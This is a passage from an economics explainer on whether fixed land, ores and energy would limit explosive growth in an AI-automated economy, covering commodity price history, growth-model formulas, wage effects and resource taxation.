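The model also gives little support for explosive growth on a fixed energy supply. If all research went into saving energy, energy efficiency would rise by an estimated rate of about 18% a year, and other technology would not improve. Growth of 30% a year would therefore need a rapidly expanding energy supply, much more research or both. Digital labour could provide more research, but Hassler and colleagues hold the total amount of research fixed.

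### When is each treatment right?

Over a few years, economists can reasonably treat almost any resource as fixed, because supply depends on existing mines, wells and power plants, and users have little time to redesign their equipment. Over a few decades of ordinary growth, treating supply as expandable fits most minerals better, because companies can find new deposits and learn to work poorer ones. After many more doublings of output, the better treatment depends on what is available beyond today's ores.

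| Resource | A few years | A few decades of ordinary growth | Many doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land area | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Oil | Nearly fixed | Expandable | Runs down, and other energy sources must replace it |
| Copper | Nearly fixed | Expandable | Much more expensive, if Skinner is right |
| Indium and other by-products | Nearly fixed | Expandable at a higher price | Depends on the cost of mining them for their own sake |
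| Lithium | Nearly fixed | Expandable | Expandable, from seawater |
| Iron and aluminium | Nearly fixed | Expandable | Expandable, given enough energy |

Land is the clearest example of an input that is fixed over any time horizon, although taller buildings and better crops can get more out of each hectare. Whether copper counts as fixed or expandable depends on how much people have already extracted, not on how much time has passed. *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that copper mining will need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings of an automated economy, which would make copper more expensive without halting growth.

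Faster growth also leaves less time for invention. Miners would have 68 years to learn to use poorer rock before copper's geological resources ran out at 3% growth, but only 16 under explosive growth. An economist who treats copper as expandable under explosive growth therefore assumes that this research can go about four times as fast.

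## Has resource scarcity slowed economic growth so far?

Resource scarcity has probably slowed growth, but only by a fraction of a percentage point a year. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because we can't observe how the economy would have grown if ore and oil had never become harder to find. Economists have instead studied resource prices, the incomes of resource owners and the productivity of mines. All this evidence comes from a world economy growing by a few percent a year, so it may not apply to one growing by 30%.

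### Resource prices

Buyers bid up the price of a resource when it becomes scarcer. In 1980 Julian Simon proposed a bet on this basis to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to deplete the planet's resources quickly. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years. Simon would pay any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

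Simon was lucky with the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. His 15 worst periods included 1980 to 1990, and his best was 1998 to 2008. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a financial trade and also find that Ehrlich should win more often than not, given a carefully chosen portfolio.

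These results don't show that Ehrlich was right, however. The 99 periods overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten is close to what you'd expect by chance. Our World in Data compared each metal's price across each calendar decade and found a roughly even split. Both men were making claims about the long run, and the prices of the five metals have changed little since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel.

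That is better evidence for Simon's view than the bet, because it shows that copper supply can grow fortyfold without copper becoming much more expensive. But that growth took about 120 years, at roughly 3% a year. At 30% a year, the next fortyfold increase would take 14 years. Mines would then produce about 920 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all of today's reserves.

Prices look less favourable across a broader set of commodities. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2017) collected prices for 40 commodities, most of them from 1850 onwards, and divided them by the US consumer price index. The updated series (Jacks, 2024) covers 42 commodities. Their average real price, weighted by the value of production in 1975, was 41% higher in 2023 than in 1900 and 47% higher than in 1950.

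The average hides large differences between commodities. Oil, gas and precious metals have become more expensive since 1900, while grains and crops such as cotton have become cheaper. Copper and nickel have risen since 1950, but aluminium, iron ore and lead have fallen. Jacks argues that some earlier studies found a general decline partly because they left out energy. The trend also depends on the starting date. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, notes that the 42-commodity index was lower in 2024 than in 1980, when oil was unusually expensive. Prices have since climbed again. In 2026 the World Bank forecast that copper, aluminium and tin would each rise by about 20% that year to record levels, before adjusting for inflation.

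Even the upward trend is too small to have slowed growth much. The 42 commodities were worth $7.4 trillion in 2019, or about 8% of world output. If their real price rises by 0.5% a year, as it has since 1950, buying the same amount costs an extra 0.04% of world output each year, and part of that is income for the sellers.

### Prices measured in hours of work

Resources look much more plentiful when economists compare their prices with wages. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* divides the price of a basket of Ehrlich's five metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to get its price in hours of work. On this measure, Simon would have won 54% of the ten-year bets. The basket became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019 because hourly pay rose more than two hundredfold while the basket's dollar price rose about thirtyfold.

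Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, found the same pattern for a wider range of resources. Relative to American manufacturing wages, coal and oil prices fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 between 1880 and 1970. Over about a century, the prices of copper, iron ore, lead and zinc fell by 1.6% to 2.4% a year. Most of these declines stopped around 1970. The clear exception was standing timber, whose price relative to wages rose by 1.5% a year from 1910 to 1986.

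Farmland is the most interesting case because its supply is closest to fixed. Its price relative to wages fell by an average of 0.8% a year after 1890, though it stopped falling around 1940 and then rose modestly. Land can become cheaper relative to labour even when its supply doesn't grow, if farmers learn to grow more on each hectare.

These figures show that resources have become less scarce relative to labour, but they are poor evidence about an economy in which AI makes labour abundant. In competitive markets, the price of land relative to wages depends on how income is divided between landowners and workers and on how many workers there are per hectare. If the division stays the same and digital labour multiplies the workforce by 50, land becomes 50 times as expensive relative to an hour of work. The long decline in resource prices relative to wages could therefore reverse without any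 resource running out.

### The natural resource share

Eden and Kuruc traced the world's natural resource share from 1970 onwards. It has stayed below 5% with no upward trend, although the population doubled and output grew about fivefold. Fossil fuels account for a disproportionate part of the share and of its swings, but the share is just as flat without them. They also plotted the United States separately, in case unreliable data from other countries had affected the result.

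The measure covers fuels and minerals in the ground, timber, cropland and pasture. It excludes urban land, so the measured share doesn't rise if a boom doubles the rent on building plots in a large city. It also omits anything nobody pays for, such as a stable climate.

The share also omits extraction costs, because it measures what owners earn from a resource, not what buyers spend on it. If a tonne of ore sells for $100 and costs $80 to mine, only the remaining $20 counts toward the share. If poorer ore then raises the mining cost to $95 and the price to $110, buyers pay more but the owner's income falls to $15. The share can therefore stay flat or fall while costs rise, so it is useful to check prices too.

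We also can't tell from the flat share how easily other inputs can replace resources. If the elasticity of substitution is one, the share would stay below 5% even if the number of machines grew fiftyfold. If the elasticity is lower, the share has stayed flat only because resource supply and resource-saving technology kept up with the rest of the economy, and it would rise if they fell behind. Resource supply grew a great deal after 1970, so the record fits both cases.

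### Estimates of the growth drag

Nordhaus also estimated how much scarcity would slow growth between 1980 and 2050. He compared a future in which the best resources run short and people turn to more expensive sources with one in which supply is unlimited at today's price. For example, a given volume of irrigation water might cost $100 now and more later as farmers drill deeper wells. In the unlimited version, a new technology supplies as much desalinated seawater as farmers want at that same price. The growth drag is the difference between the growth rates in the two futures.

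| Source of the drag | Output lost by 2050 | Growth drag, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas and other fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Global warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| Total | 19.4% | 0.309 |

The total drag of 0.31 percentage points would reduce growth per person from 1.6% to about 1.3% a year. Fuels, minerals and land account for about 0.24 points of it. Nordhaus set the drag from entropy, Georgescu-Roegen's concern, at zero because the estimate for fuels already includes the cost of using up concentrated energy, and because the Sun supplies far more energy than people use.

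The quality of these estimates varies. The figure for fuels comes from a detailed energy model, but the figure for minerals extends a study of copper to other metals. The figure for land is simply land's share of income multiplied by the growth rate. Nordhaus calls all the estimates extremely tentative.

They are also projections, so they don't show how much scarcity had already slowed growth. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the 1970s. American labour productivity grew about 1.5 percentage points more slowly from 1973 to 1980 than from 1948 to 1973. Studies attributed roughly a quarter of a point of this slowdown to resource depletion, a noticeable effect but only about a sixth of the total.

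Two economists commented on the paper, and both broadly accepted its conclusion. Martin Weitzman mainly objected that spending on clean-up understates the cost of pollution. Where clean-up is difficult, it is better to respond partly by producing less, so the true drag could be two or three times what the spending suggests. Tripling the figure for local pollution would raise the total drag to about 0.4 points. Weitzman was also less certain than Nordhaus about the distant future. Most nineteenth-century economists had expected growth to end, and Weitzman saw no reason why economists couldn't change their minds again.

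Robert Stavins thought the real danger lay with renewable resources. A copper deposit usually has an owner with a reason to make it last, but nobody owns the fish in the open sea. A species can also collapse before people have caught the last animal. Blue whales were still declining decades after governments banned hunting them, possibly because too few remained to find mates. Market prices are a poor warning of such losses, and they can't reflect scarcity that traders don't know about.

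In the projection, output would become about six times as large over 70 years without the drag from scarce fuels, minerals and land, which reduces that final output by about 15%. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach six times its size in less than seven years. If scarcity still reduced output by 15% by then, growth would fall from 30% to about 27% a year.

That calculation could be wrong in either direction. It may overstate the cost of depletion, which depends on how much people have extracted in total. An economy that grows sixfold in seven years extracts only about a tenth as much along the way as one that takes 70. But the calculation assumes that suppliers and engineers could make 70 years' worth of adjustments in seven, and it doesn't cover growth beyond six times the original size.

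### What the price of oil in the ground implies

A later paper, Weitzman's *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* (1999), uses the expectations built into market prices instead of projecting supply and demand. Weitzman reasons that owners can leave oil in the ground, so if traders expected the end of oil to be disastrous, owners would hold it back to sell later, and it would already be very expensive.

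In 1994 a tonne of oil sold for $113 and cost about $57 to extract from the more expensive wells, leaving a resource rent of $56. The world produced 3 billion tonnes, so the total rent was about $170 billion. Adding natural gas, two kinds of coal and ten other minerals brings the total to $341 billion, or 1.5% of the world's net output. Under the model's assumptions, this percentage equals the average consumption lost, now and in the future, because minerals run out. Allowing for future technological progress reduces the loss to 1.1%.

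A permanent loss of 1% is about as bad as losing six months of growth at 2% a year. Weitzman doubts that the loss could exceed 2%, and estimates that technological progress matters about 40 times as much as depletion. Oil and gas account for 83% of resource rents and copper for less than 3%, so metals barely affect the result.

But the estimate is much less relevant to explosive growth, because it compares the real world with one in which mines and wells supply the same quantities as in 1994, at the same cost, forever. An automated economy that needed 50 times as much copper would run short in that hypothetical world too. The 1% includes what people lose because supply must eventually decline, but not what they lose if supply can't grow.

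The low rents reflect traders' expectations in 1994 as well as geology, and few traders can have expected growth of 30% a year. If traders came to expect such growth, owners of ore would hold out for higher prices well before it arrived, unless interest rates rose enough to make waiting unattractive.

### Poorer ore and more productive mines

Miners have used up much of the best ore, so they must dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. If technology had not kept up, each hour of work in a mine would have produced less and less metal.

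Mostly the opposite happened. The table compounds the growth rates that Nordhaus gives for output per hour of work in the United States.

| Industry | Output per hour in 1989, compared with 1947 |
|---|---|
| Iron mining | 5.0 times |
| Coal mining | 4.6 times |
| Copper mining | 4.5 times |
| All businesses except farms | 2.1 times |
| Oil and gas | about the same as in 1959 |

Productivity in metal and coal mining rose about twice as fast as in business generally, although it was weak in both copper and coal between 1965 and 1973. In oil and gas, output per hour fell by more than half between 1973 and 1982 and then partly recovered. Depletion probably explains some of the fall, but very high oil prices in those years also made it profitable to drill wells that companies would otherwise have ignored.

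Output per hour doesn't account for energy use, which can rise when a mine replaces workers with bigger lorries that burn more diesel. The metal's price covers diesel, machinery and labour together, so it is a better measure of total cost. Copper's real price is close to its 1900 level despite the poorer ore, which suggests that improvements elsewhere have roughly offset the cost of any extra energy. They might not if energy became expensive.

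Reserves have not shrunk either. According to the Hoover Institution, the world had 19 billion tonnes of iron ore reserves in 1950. Miners extracted 37.6 billion tonnes over the next 50 years, yet reserves in 2000 were 140 billion tonnes.

All of these gains took time. Output per hour in copper mining rose by an average of about 3.7% a year, so it more than doubled in the 23 years an economy takes to double at 3% growth. At 30% growth, the economy doubles in 2.6 years, and miners would become only about 10% more productive in that time at the old pace. To offset falling ore grades as well as they did in the past, they would have to improve their methods nearly ten times as fast.

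### Past accelerations and the next one

Scarcity may have done so little to slow growth because growth itself has been slow. In both Nordhaus's model and Trammell and Korinek's, resources that account for a small share of income today can eventually cap growth if they are hard to replace. Their share could start to rise quickly, as fuel's did when prices jumped in the 1970s. Research into saving fuel took far longer to produce results than an explosively growing economy would take to double in size.

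Optimists can reply that people also feared scarcity when growth accelerated in the past. In the historical data Davidson uses, the growth rate of world output rose about tenfold between 1400 and 1900. Malthus expected farmland to hold back living standards, and in 1865 Jevons worried that Britain would exhaust its coal. Both wrote before most of the industrial era's growth. Kirchner cites a classic 1963 study by Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse, which found no increase in resource scarcity in the United States between 1870 and 1957, while the country industrialized. Faster growth also paid for more exploration, research and railways to remote deposits.

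Commodity prices give this reply some support. Jacks identifies 91 completed cycles in which the price of a commodity rose at least 20% above its long-run trend and later fell back. Many coincided with bursts of industrialisation, first in the United States, then in Europe and Japan after the Second World War. Demand exceeded the capacity of mines and wells, prices rose, and companies responded with new supply and better technology. The latest cycle began in 1996 as China industrialised, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point by 2023. Kirchner finds it remarkable that commodity markets adjusted so readily to growth on China's scale.

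These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The tenfold acceleration before 1900 took five centuries rather than a decade or two. China could outbid slower-growing countries for copper and iron ore, but there would be no such countries to outbid if the whole world were growing at that speed. Supply also responded slowly. In most of the cycles that Jacks studied, prices rose for 10 to 20 years before they began to return to trend. An economy growing by 30% a year would be 14 times as large after ten years and 190 times as large after 20. Digital labour might speed up exploration and construction, but we can't tell from past booms by how much.

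## How fast can output grow if machines replace labour but land stays fixed?

No economy has ever run without workers, so economists can study this question only with models. In some models, output grows by 20% a year on a fixed amount of land for as long as technology improves, while in others it barely doubles in total. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about how easily machines can make up for a shortage of land.

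### Machines that build machines

In an economy that needs nothing but machines, output is proportional to their number. Trammell and Korinek write this as

Y = A·K

where K is the stock of machines and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate sA − d. In the earlier example, $100 of machinery yields $50 of output a year, the owners reinvest half of that, and $5 worth of machinery wears out, so the stock grows by 20% a year.

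Under full automation every machine brings its own operator, so the millionth adds as much as the first.

When better technology raises A as well, the number of robots in Trammell and Korinek's illustration doubles in the first year and triples in the second. People might save a smaller share of their income as they got richer, but under the usual assumptions about saving, that share wouldn't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration, because the return on saving rises along with A.

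All this holds only if production needs nothing but machines. A robot factory also needs a site, and once good sites run short, each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

### Adding a fixed amount of land

The earlier production function with land raised capital, labour and land (X) each to a power equal to its share of income. Full automation hands labour's power to capital, because machines now do the work:

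Y = A · K^(1−κ) · X^κ

Here κ is land's share of income. Trammell and Korinek call X "land" for brevity, but it can be anything that production needs and investment can't increase. Their version still includes human workers, whose share of the workforce shrinks towards zero as machines multiply.

In the long run machines again grow as fast as output, and the same steps as in the earlier model now give

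g_Y = g_A / κ

If technology improves by 1% a year and land earns 5% of income, output grows by 20% a year. Before automation, with a constant population and capital earning a third of income, the same progress raises output by only about 1.5% a year.

The gap comes from reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which is enough to build 1% more machines. Under full automation, those machines raise output by another 0.95%, and the gains are used to build still more machines. The rounds add up to 1% + 0.95% + 0.90% + …, or 20%. Before automation, each round is only a third as large as the last because there are no extra workers to operate the extra machines, and the total is 1.5%.

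In this formula, raising land's share from 5% to 10% would halve long-run growth to 10% a year, and lowering it to 2.5% would double growth to 40%. With a 5% share, explosive growth would require technology to improve by about 1.5% a year, which is not unusual by past standards.

When the model includes a fixed supply of land, steady technological progress produces a constant growth rate rather than endless acceleration. Trammell and Korinek regard this difference as a technicality when land's share is small, since constant growth of 20% would transform the world quickly enough.

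If technology stands still, the formula gives zero, so growth can't last, but it can take a very long time to fade. With the machines that yield $50 per $100 and a 5% share for land, output grows by 19% a year at first, by 16% once it has risen tenfold and by 14% once it has risen a hundredfold. Growth ends when $100 of machinery yields only $10, because the half that owners reinvest then only replaces what wears out. By that time output is about 19 trillion times its starting level.

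The last figure is not credible, because it follows from the Cobb–Douglas assumption that output per hectare can rise forever if people add enough machines. Daly's giant cake example criticises the same assumption. The calculation still shows that fixed land hardly restrains the first few doublings when the elasticity of substitution is one and land's share is small.

For the same reason, g_A/κ is a poor forecast of growth in the first decades. Suppose $100 of machinery yields $30 a year instead of $50. With technology improving by 1% a year, output initially grows by 10.5% a year. The formula still gives an eventual rate of 20%, but after 50 years growth has reached only about 14%. Early growth depends mainly on how quickly the output from machines can fund more machines, and land's share determines how long that pace can last.

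X could also be a human skill. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that handling objects takes far more computation than reasoning does, so some physical work may take decades to automate. In a numerical example that gives thinking and physical work equal weight, machines take over the thinking after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. Between those dates, human physical labour is the fixed input and earns half of all income. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, an economy that stayed at that stage would grow by 2% a year, not 20%. Bara's figures are rough, and the long delay comes from assuming that physical work takes ten million times as much computation as thinking. But the example shows that land matters only if it is the last input that investment can't supply.

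### Hanson's version

Trammell and Korinek take their approach from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, the exponents on labour, computers and other capital add up to 0.77, so doubling all three raises output by only about 70%. The model has no separate term for land, but the missing 0.23 works like a fixed input that earns 23% of income.

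Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years. While people do the work, the economy grows by 4.3% a year. After computers take over that work, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

That is more than twice the 20% in the previous example, even though the fixed input is much larger. Cheaper computers explain nearly all of this growth. Before automation, computers account for 2% of production in Hanson's example, so their falling price hardly matters. Afterwards they also do the work that labour used to do, and their share rises to 27%. Every fall in price then lets the same investment buy many more machine workers. If computer prices stopped falling, growth after automation would be 1% divided by 0.23, or 4.3% a year, no faster than before.

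The result therefore depends on computer prices continuing to halve every two years while the number of computers grows enormously, even though these computers need metal, power and sites. The price of a robot's body has not been falling that fast. Hanson also assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that machines never wear out.

Hanson nevertheless calls the estimate conservative, because it assumes that technology doesn't improve any faster in a faster-growing economy. One variant instead lets technology improve with experience of production. Growth then accelerates without limit once labour's weight in production falls from 25% to 24%. This sensitivity makes the variant fragile, and Hanson sets it aside. Raising the weights of the inputs by a fifth, which shrinks the implied weight of the fixed input from 23% to about 8%, cuts the doubling time from 18 months to less than six.

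### When machines can't easily replace land

The analysis so far assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between land and machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) considers an elasticity below one, where land is harder to replace. Output then cannot grow past a limit, and landowners eventually receive all the income.

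We can work out how high the limit is. Measure output, machines and land as multiples of today's levels, so that each starts at 1 and land stays there. With σ as the elasticity, the production function for values below one is

Y = [(1 − κ)·K^(−(1−σ)/σ) + κ]^(−σ/(1−σ))

where K now covers everything that machines supply, including work. As K grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and only κ remains. Output therefore approaches

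Y_max = (1/κ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 and a land share of 5%, the function reduces to 1/Y = 0.95/K + 0.05. An economy with 19 times as many machines then produces 10 times as much. With 361 times as many, it produces 19 times as much, and adding more machines can never raise output above 20 times its original level.

Land's share of income rises as output grows, and equals κ·Y^((1−σ)/σ). At σ = 0.5, the share is 5% times output relative to its starting level, so it reaches half of all income when output has grown tenfold.

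The table gives the ceiling for several elasticities. The last three columns show how fast output grows at each stage if every $100 of machinery yields $50 at first, owners reinvest half of that yield, $5 worth of the machinery wears out, and technology doesn't improve. Growth starts at 19% in every row.

| Elasticity | Ceiling on output | Output when land takes half of income | Growth once output has doubled | Once it is 10 times | Once it is 100 times |
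|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 times today's | 1.8 times | 2% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 10 times | 17% | 4% | – |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times | 10,000 times | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| 1 | none | never | 18% | 16% | 14% |

The rows are similar at first and then diverge. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles in about four years and rises tenfold in about 20, and then growth nearly stops. During the first doubling, it would be hard to tell this economy from one with an elasticity of 0.8, which still has most of its growth ahead.

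Output also stops growing somewhat below the ceiling, because each added machine yields less and replacing worn-out machines eventually takes all the investment. In this example, output levels off at about 16 times today's level if the elasticity is 0.5, and at about 2,800 times if it is 0.8.

No one has measured the elasticity for an economy with many times today's machinery. It is probably well below one in the short run and higher once engineers have time to redesign things, as the American fuel data suggest. Values from 0.2 to 0.8 imply anything from an early halt to effectively unlimited growth, so we can't use the ceiling formula to forecast growth. But the formula does show that the limit could be near even if the resource share is small today.

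The ceiling also depends on the starting share, and 5% could be too low or too high. At an elasticity of 0.5, a share of 10% lowers the ceiling to 10 times today's output. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the share is much higher if it includes urban land. But people pay for urban land mainly to be near other people, and robot factories have less reason to be near people. The share could also be lower, because part of the 5% goes to the owners of ores and fuels, whose supply can expand for some time. If truly fixed inputs earned only 2%, the ceiling would be 50 times today's output.

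Better technology raises the limit on output, but it increases growth much less than in the Cobb–Douglas case, where the elasticity of substitution is one. Once machines are so plentiful that only land limits output, output can grow only as fast as people learn to get more from each hectare. If that rate is 1% a year, the economy grows by 1% a year, compared with 20% in the Cobb–Douglas case.

The rate might not stay at 1%, though, because scarcity can redirect research towards land as it did towards fuel. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, all research eventually goes into making land more productive. That could mean taller factories, more efficient solar panels or crops grown in stacked trays. Digital researchers could do far more of this work than people, but for explosive growth they would have to make land yield 30% more every year.

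Trammell and Korinek assume, rather than estimate, an elasticity of substitution of one between land and other inputs. This is a reasonable compromise between assuming that fixed land puts a hard limit on output and assuming that it doesn't slow growth. The 20% growth rate depends entirely on this choice.

### Can research outrun the shortage?

In the models above, technology mostly improves at a fixed rate, however many researchers there are. If machines can do research, more output pays for more researchers, who improve technology and so raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much fixed inputs would have to weaken this loop to stop growth from accelerating.

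They start from an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much harder ideas have become to find. The estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises American productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Suppose doubling all the inputs investment can supply, with technology unchanged, multiplies output by 2^d. Doubling both these inputs and research effort then multiplies output by 2^(d + 0.32).

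When d is above 0.68, output more than doubles. The extra output allows a still larger expansion, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Below 0.68, output less than doubles and growth slows.

With a fixed amount of land, d is one minus land's share of income. A share of 5% gives 0.95, well above the threshold. Land's share would have to be 32% to stop the acceleration. So if the elasticity is one and the share stays at 5%, fixed land doesn't hold growth to the constant 20% that Trammell and Korinek derive by assuming steady technological progress.

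The argument is weaker if land is hard to replace, because land's share then rises as output grows. If technology does not improve, the share passes 32% when output reaches 1.6 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.2, 6.4 times at 0.5 and about 1,700 times at 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise this problem. They say returns to labour and capital are now well above the threshold, which is good evidence that full automation would speed up growth for a while, but they accept that the acceleration might end before growth reaches 30% a year.

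They also try to judge the risk from history alone. World growth has become about 30 times faster since the early agricultural era, or 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). During that time they count one new bottleneck, the slow growth of the human population once it no longer rose with income. Explosive growth needs one more factor of ten. A standard rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened gives

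1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

as the probability that another bottleneck appears first. A single past case is very little to go on, and deciding what counts as a bottleneck takes judgement. Still, 40% is a useful reminder that a limit nobody has thought of could matter more than land.

Erdil and Besiroglu think the true probability is substantially lower, partly because returns to labour and capital are high. Another reason is that replacing scarce workers with plentiful digital ones could produce explosive growth for some time, even without faster research. They conclude that fixed inputs are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth.

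That conclusion seems fair for the question of whether growth reaches 30% at all, since this needs only a few doublings of output before land becomes scarce. But economists measured today's returns in economies where workers were the scarce input and land was cheap, so these measurements can't show how returns behave after output has grown tenfold. We can therefore infer little from the conclusion about how rich an automated economy could eventually become.

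### Wages when land is scarce

Once a machine can do a job, no employer will pay a person much more than the machine costs. If a computer that can do a bookkeeper's work costs $5,000 a year in electricity, interest and wear, a human bookkeeper who asks for $30,000 won't find a job. Bara describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replicate human work. In Hanson's model, wages fall along with computer prices, halving about every two years, and could drop below what a person needs to live on.

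This outcome depends on machines being perfect replacements for people. If machines are better at some jobs than others, people can specialise in what they do relatively well. Their work then becomes more valuable as machines multiply, just as a small country can gain from trading with a large one. Trammell and Korinek find that, without a land constraint, wages would then rise rapidly even if technology improved only the machines.

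Scarce land works against that gain, because each new machine leaves less land for every worker. Trammell and Korinek derive a condition for wages to rise when technology improves only machines. In effect, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people must be less than one divided by land's share of income. If that share is 5%, the limit is 20, so wages rise unless machines are nearly perfect replacements for people. If the share were half, the limit would be 2.

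Wages can rise much more slowly than output. If land's share of income is 5% and the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 5, wages would grow by about 3% a year while output grew by 20%.

If machines are perfect replacements for labour, the effect on wages and land rents depends on how hard land is to replace. Suppose output grows tenfold with no change in technology and land starts with 5% of income. With an elasticity of substitution of one between land and machines, wages fall by 11% and land rents rise tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages fall by 72% and rents rise a hundredfold. Ricardo's farmers bid up the rent of the river field in the same way, but here the added demand for land comes from machines.

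Workers could end up worse off even if their wages bought as many manufactured goods as before. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people need land to live on as well as to produce things. If the rich took the best places near a city's centre, workers would pay more for housing or spend longer getting to work.

### Who would receive the income?

In all the models, wages become a tiny fraction of income under full automation, but the models differ on whether machine owners or landowners receive the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between land and machines is one, machine owners keep 95% of income permanently. If it is lower, machine owners receive most of the income at first, but landowners eventually receive nearly all of it.

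Trammell expects something like the second pattern. The natural resource share could stay low for a long time but would presumably rise to 100% as technology approached its limits and people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. For now, cheap land is plentiful. The price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

How long land's share of income stays low depends on the growth rate as well as the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.8, the share would reach half only after output had grown 10,000-fold, but with an elasticity of 0.5, tenfold growth would be enough. At a constant 30% a year, output would grow tenfold in less than nine years. But growth would slow as land's share rose, so reaching half would take longer than that.

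Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue instead that computers and robots will be the bottleneck and that their owners' share of income will rise towards 100%. They divide production between physical capital and the thinking that directs it. AI software is easy to copy, so the hardware it runs on becomes the scarcer of the two. But their framework leaves out land and energy, so it can't show that machines would be scarcer than land. Their argument fits a period when factories can't yet make enough chips and robots. Investment can supply more of both, so they are less likely than land to remain scarce for ever.

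Machines can't multiply some things besides land. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives examples including historical artefacts, patents and natural beaches. People may also keep paying for concerts and sports with human performers. These all take a small share of spending today. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American output, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation for less than 0.6%. Any of them could come to dominate spending as other goods became cheap, so land's share of income need not reach 100% even if land stays scarce. If people spent half their income on live music, landowners could receive only part of the other half.

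### Taxing land and energy

Taxes on resource rents are an obvious way to share this income with people who own neither land nor machines. A tax on robots gives people a reason to build fewer of them or put them in another country, but a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and owners can't move it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments could use taxes on resource rents to compensate workers without reducing output, so that automation would leave everyone better off.

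In practice, governments have to separate the value of the land from the value of what people have added to it. Buyers of a farm pay one price for the soil and the irrigation system. A tax that also falls on the irrigation system discourages farmers from building one.

Trammell raises a more basic difficulty, that the tax can't collect more than the land earns. If a field brings in $100 a year and the tax is $110, nobody will want to own it. As long as resources earn 5% of income, a resource tax can raise at most that 5%. Machine owners keep nearly all the rest, so Trammell concludes that such taxes can't contain inequality and that governments would need to tax capital as well. Capital taxes would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people save. They would also require countries to cooperate, because if only one country taxed machines, new investment would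 go elsewhere.

If output grew by 30% a year for 15 years, it would reach about 51 times today's level. If resource rents were 5% of that output, taxing them fully would raise about two and a half times today's world income. Divided equally among the same number of people, this would give everyone more than twice today's average income. A resource tax could therefore prevent poverty after explosive growth, even though it left most of the new wealth with the owners of machines. It would do much less at the start, when workers were losing their jobs and output hadn't yet risen much.

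Some economists propose a tax on energy. Growiec and colleagues note that it would be easy to administer, since electricity meters already record how much each data centre uses, and that it would encourage firms to design more efficient chips. A tax on polluting fuels would also make users pay for damage they now impose on others.

But the supply of electricity, unlike that of land, can grow with investment, so a general energy tax discourages people from building power plants and slows the growth it is meant to share. A tax on the sites where solar panels stand would avoid that problem, provided it didn't rise when someone installed better panels.

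Resource taxes would also raise very different amounts in different countries. Trammell observes that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, and that countries with the right resources might still catch up with richer ones after automation. Most poor countries couldn't rely on this. Even if they owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5% of world income at the share resources earn today. Foreigners also own some of the resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's, though a land tax would reach those owners too, since they can't move the land.

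## How far could automated industry expand before ores and fuels slowed it?

The growth models in the last section treat all machines as alike and all resources as a single input called land. But with industrial statistics on how much steel, fuel and equipment each industry uses, economists can work out how fast an economy could copy its own machinery and which resources would run short first.

The most detailed analysis is *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder finds that poorer metal ores would hardly slow a fully automated economy during its first few doublings, but that oil would become scarce after about one. Switching to solar panels with batteries, or to nuclear power, would cut the maximum growth rate by around 40%.

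### How fast can machinery copy itself?

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. For example, aircraft makers buy aluminium, and aluminium smelters buy ore and electricity. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, which distinguish 398 industries, along with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly these assets wear out.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy can sustain. The method is easiest to follow with two industries, a steelworks and a machine shop, which both use the same kind of machine.

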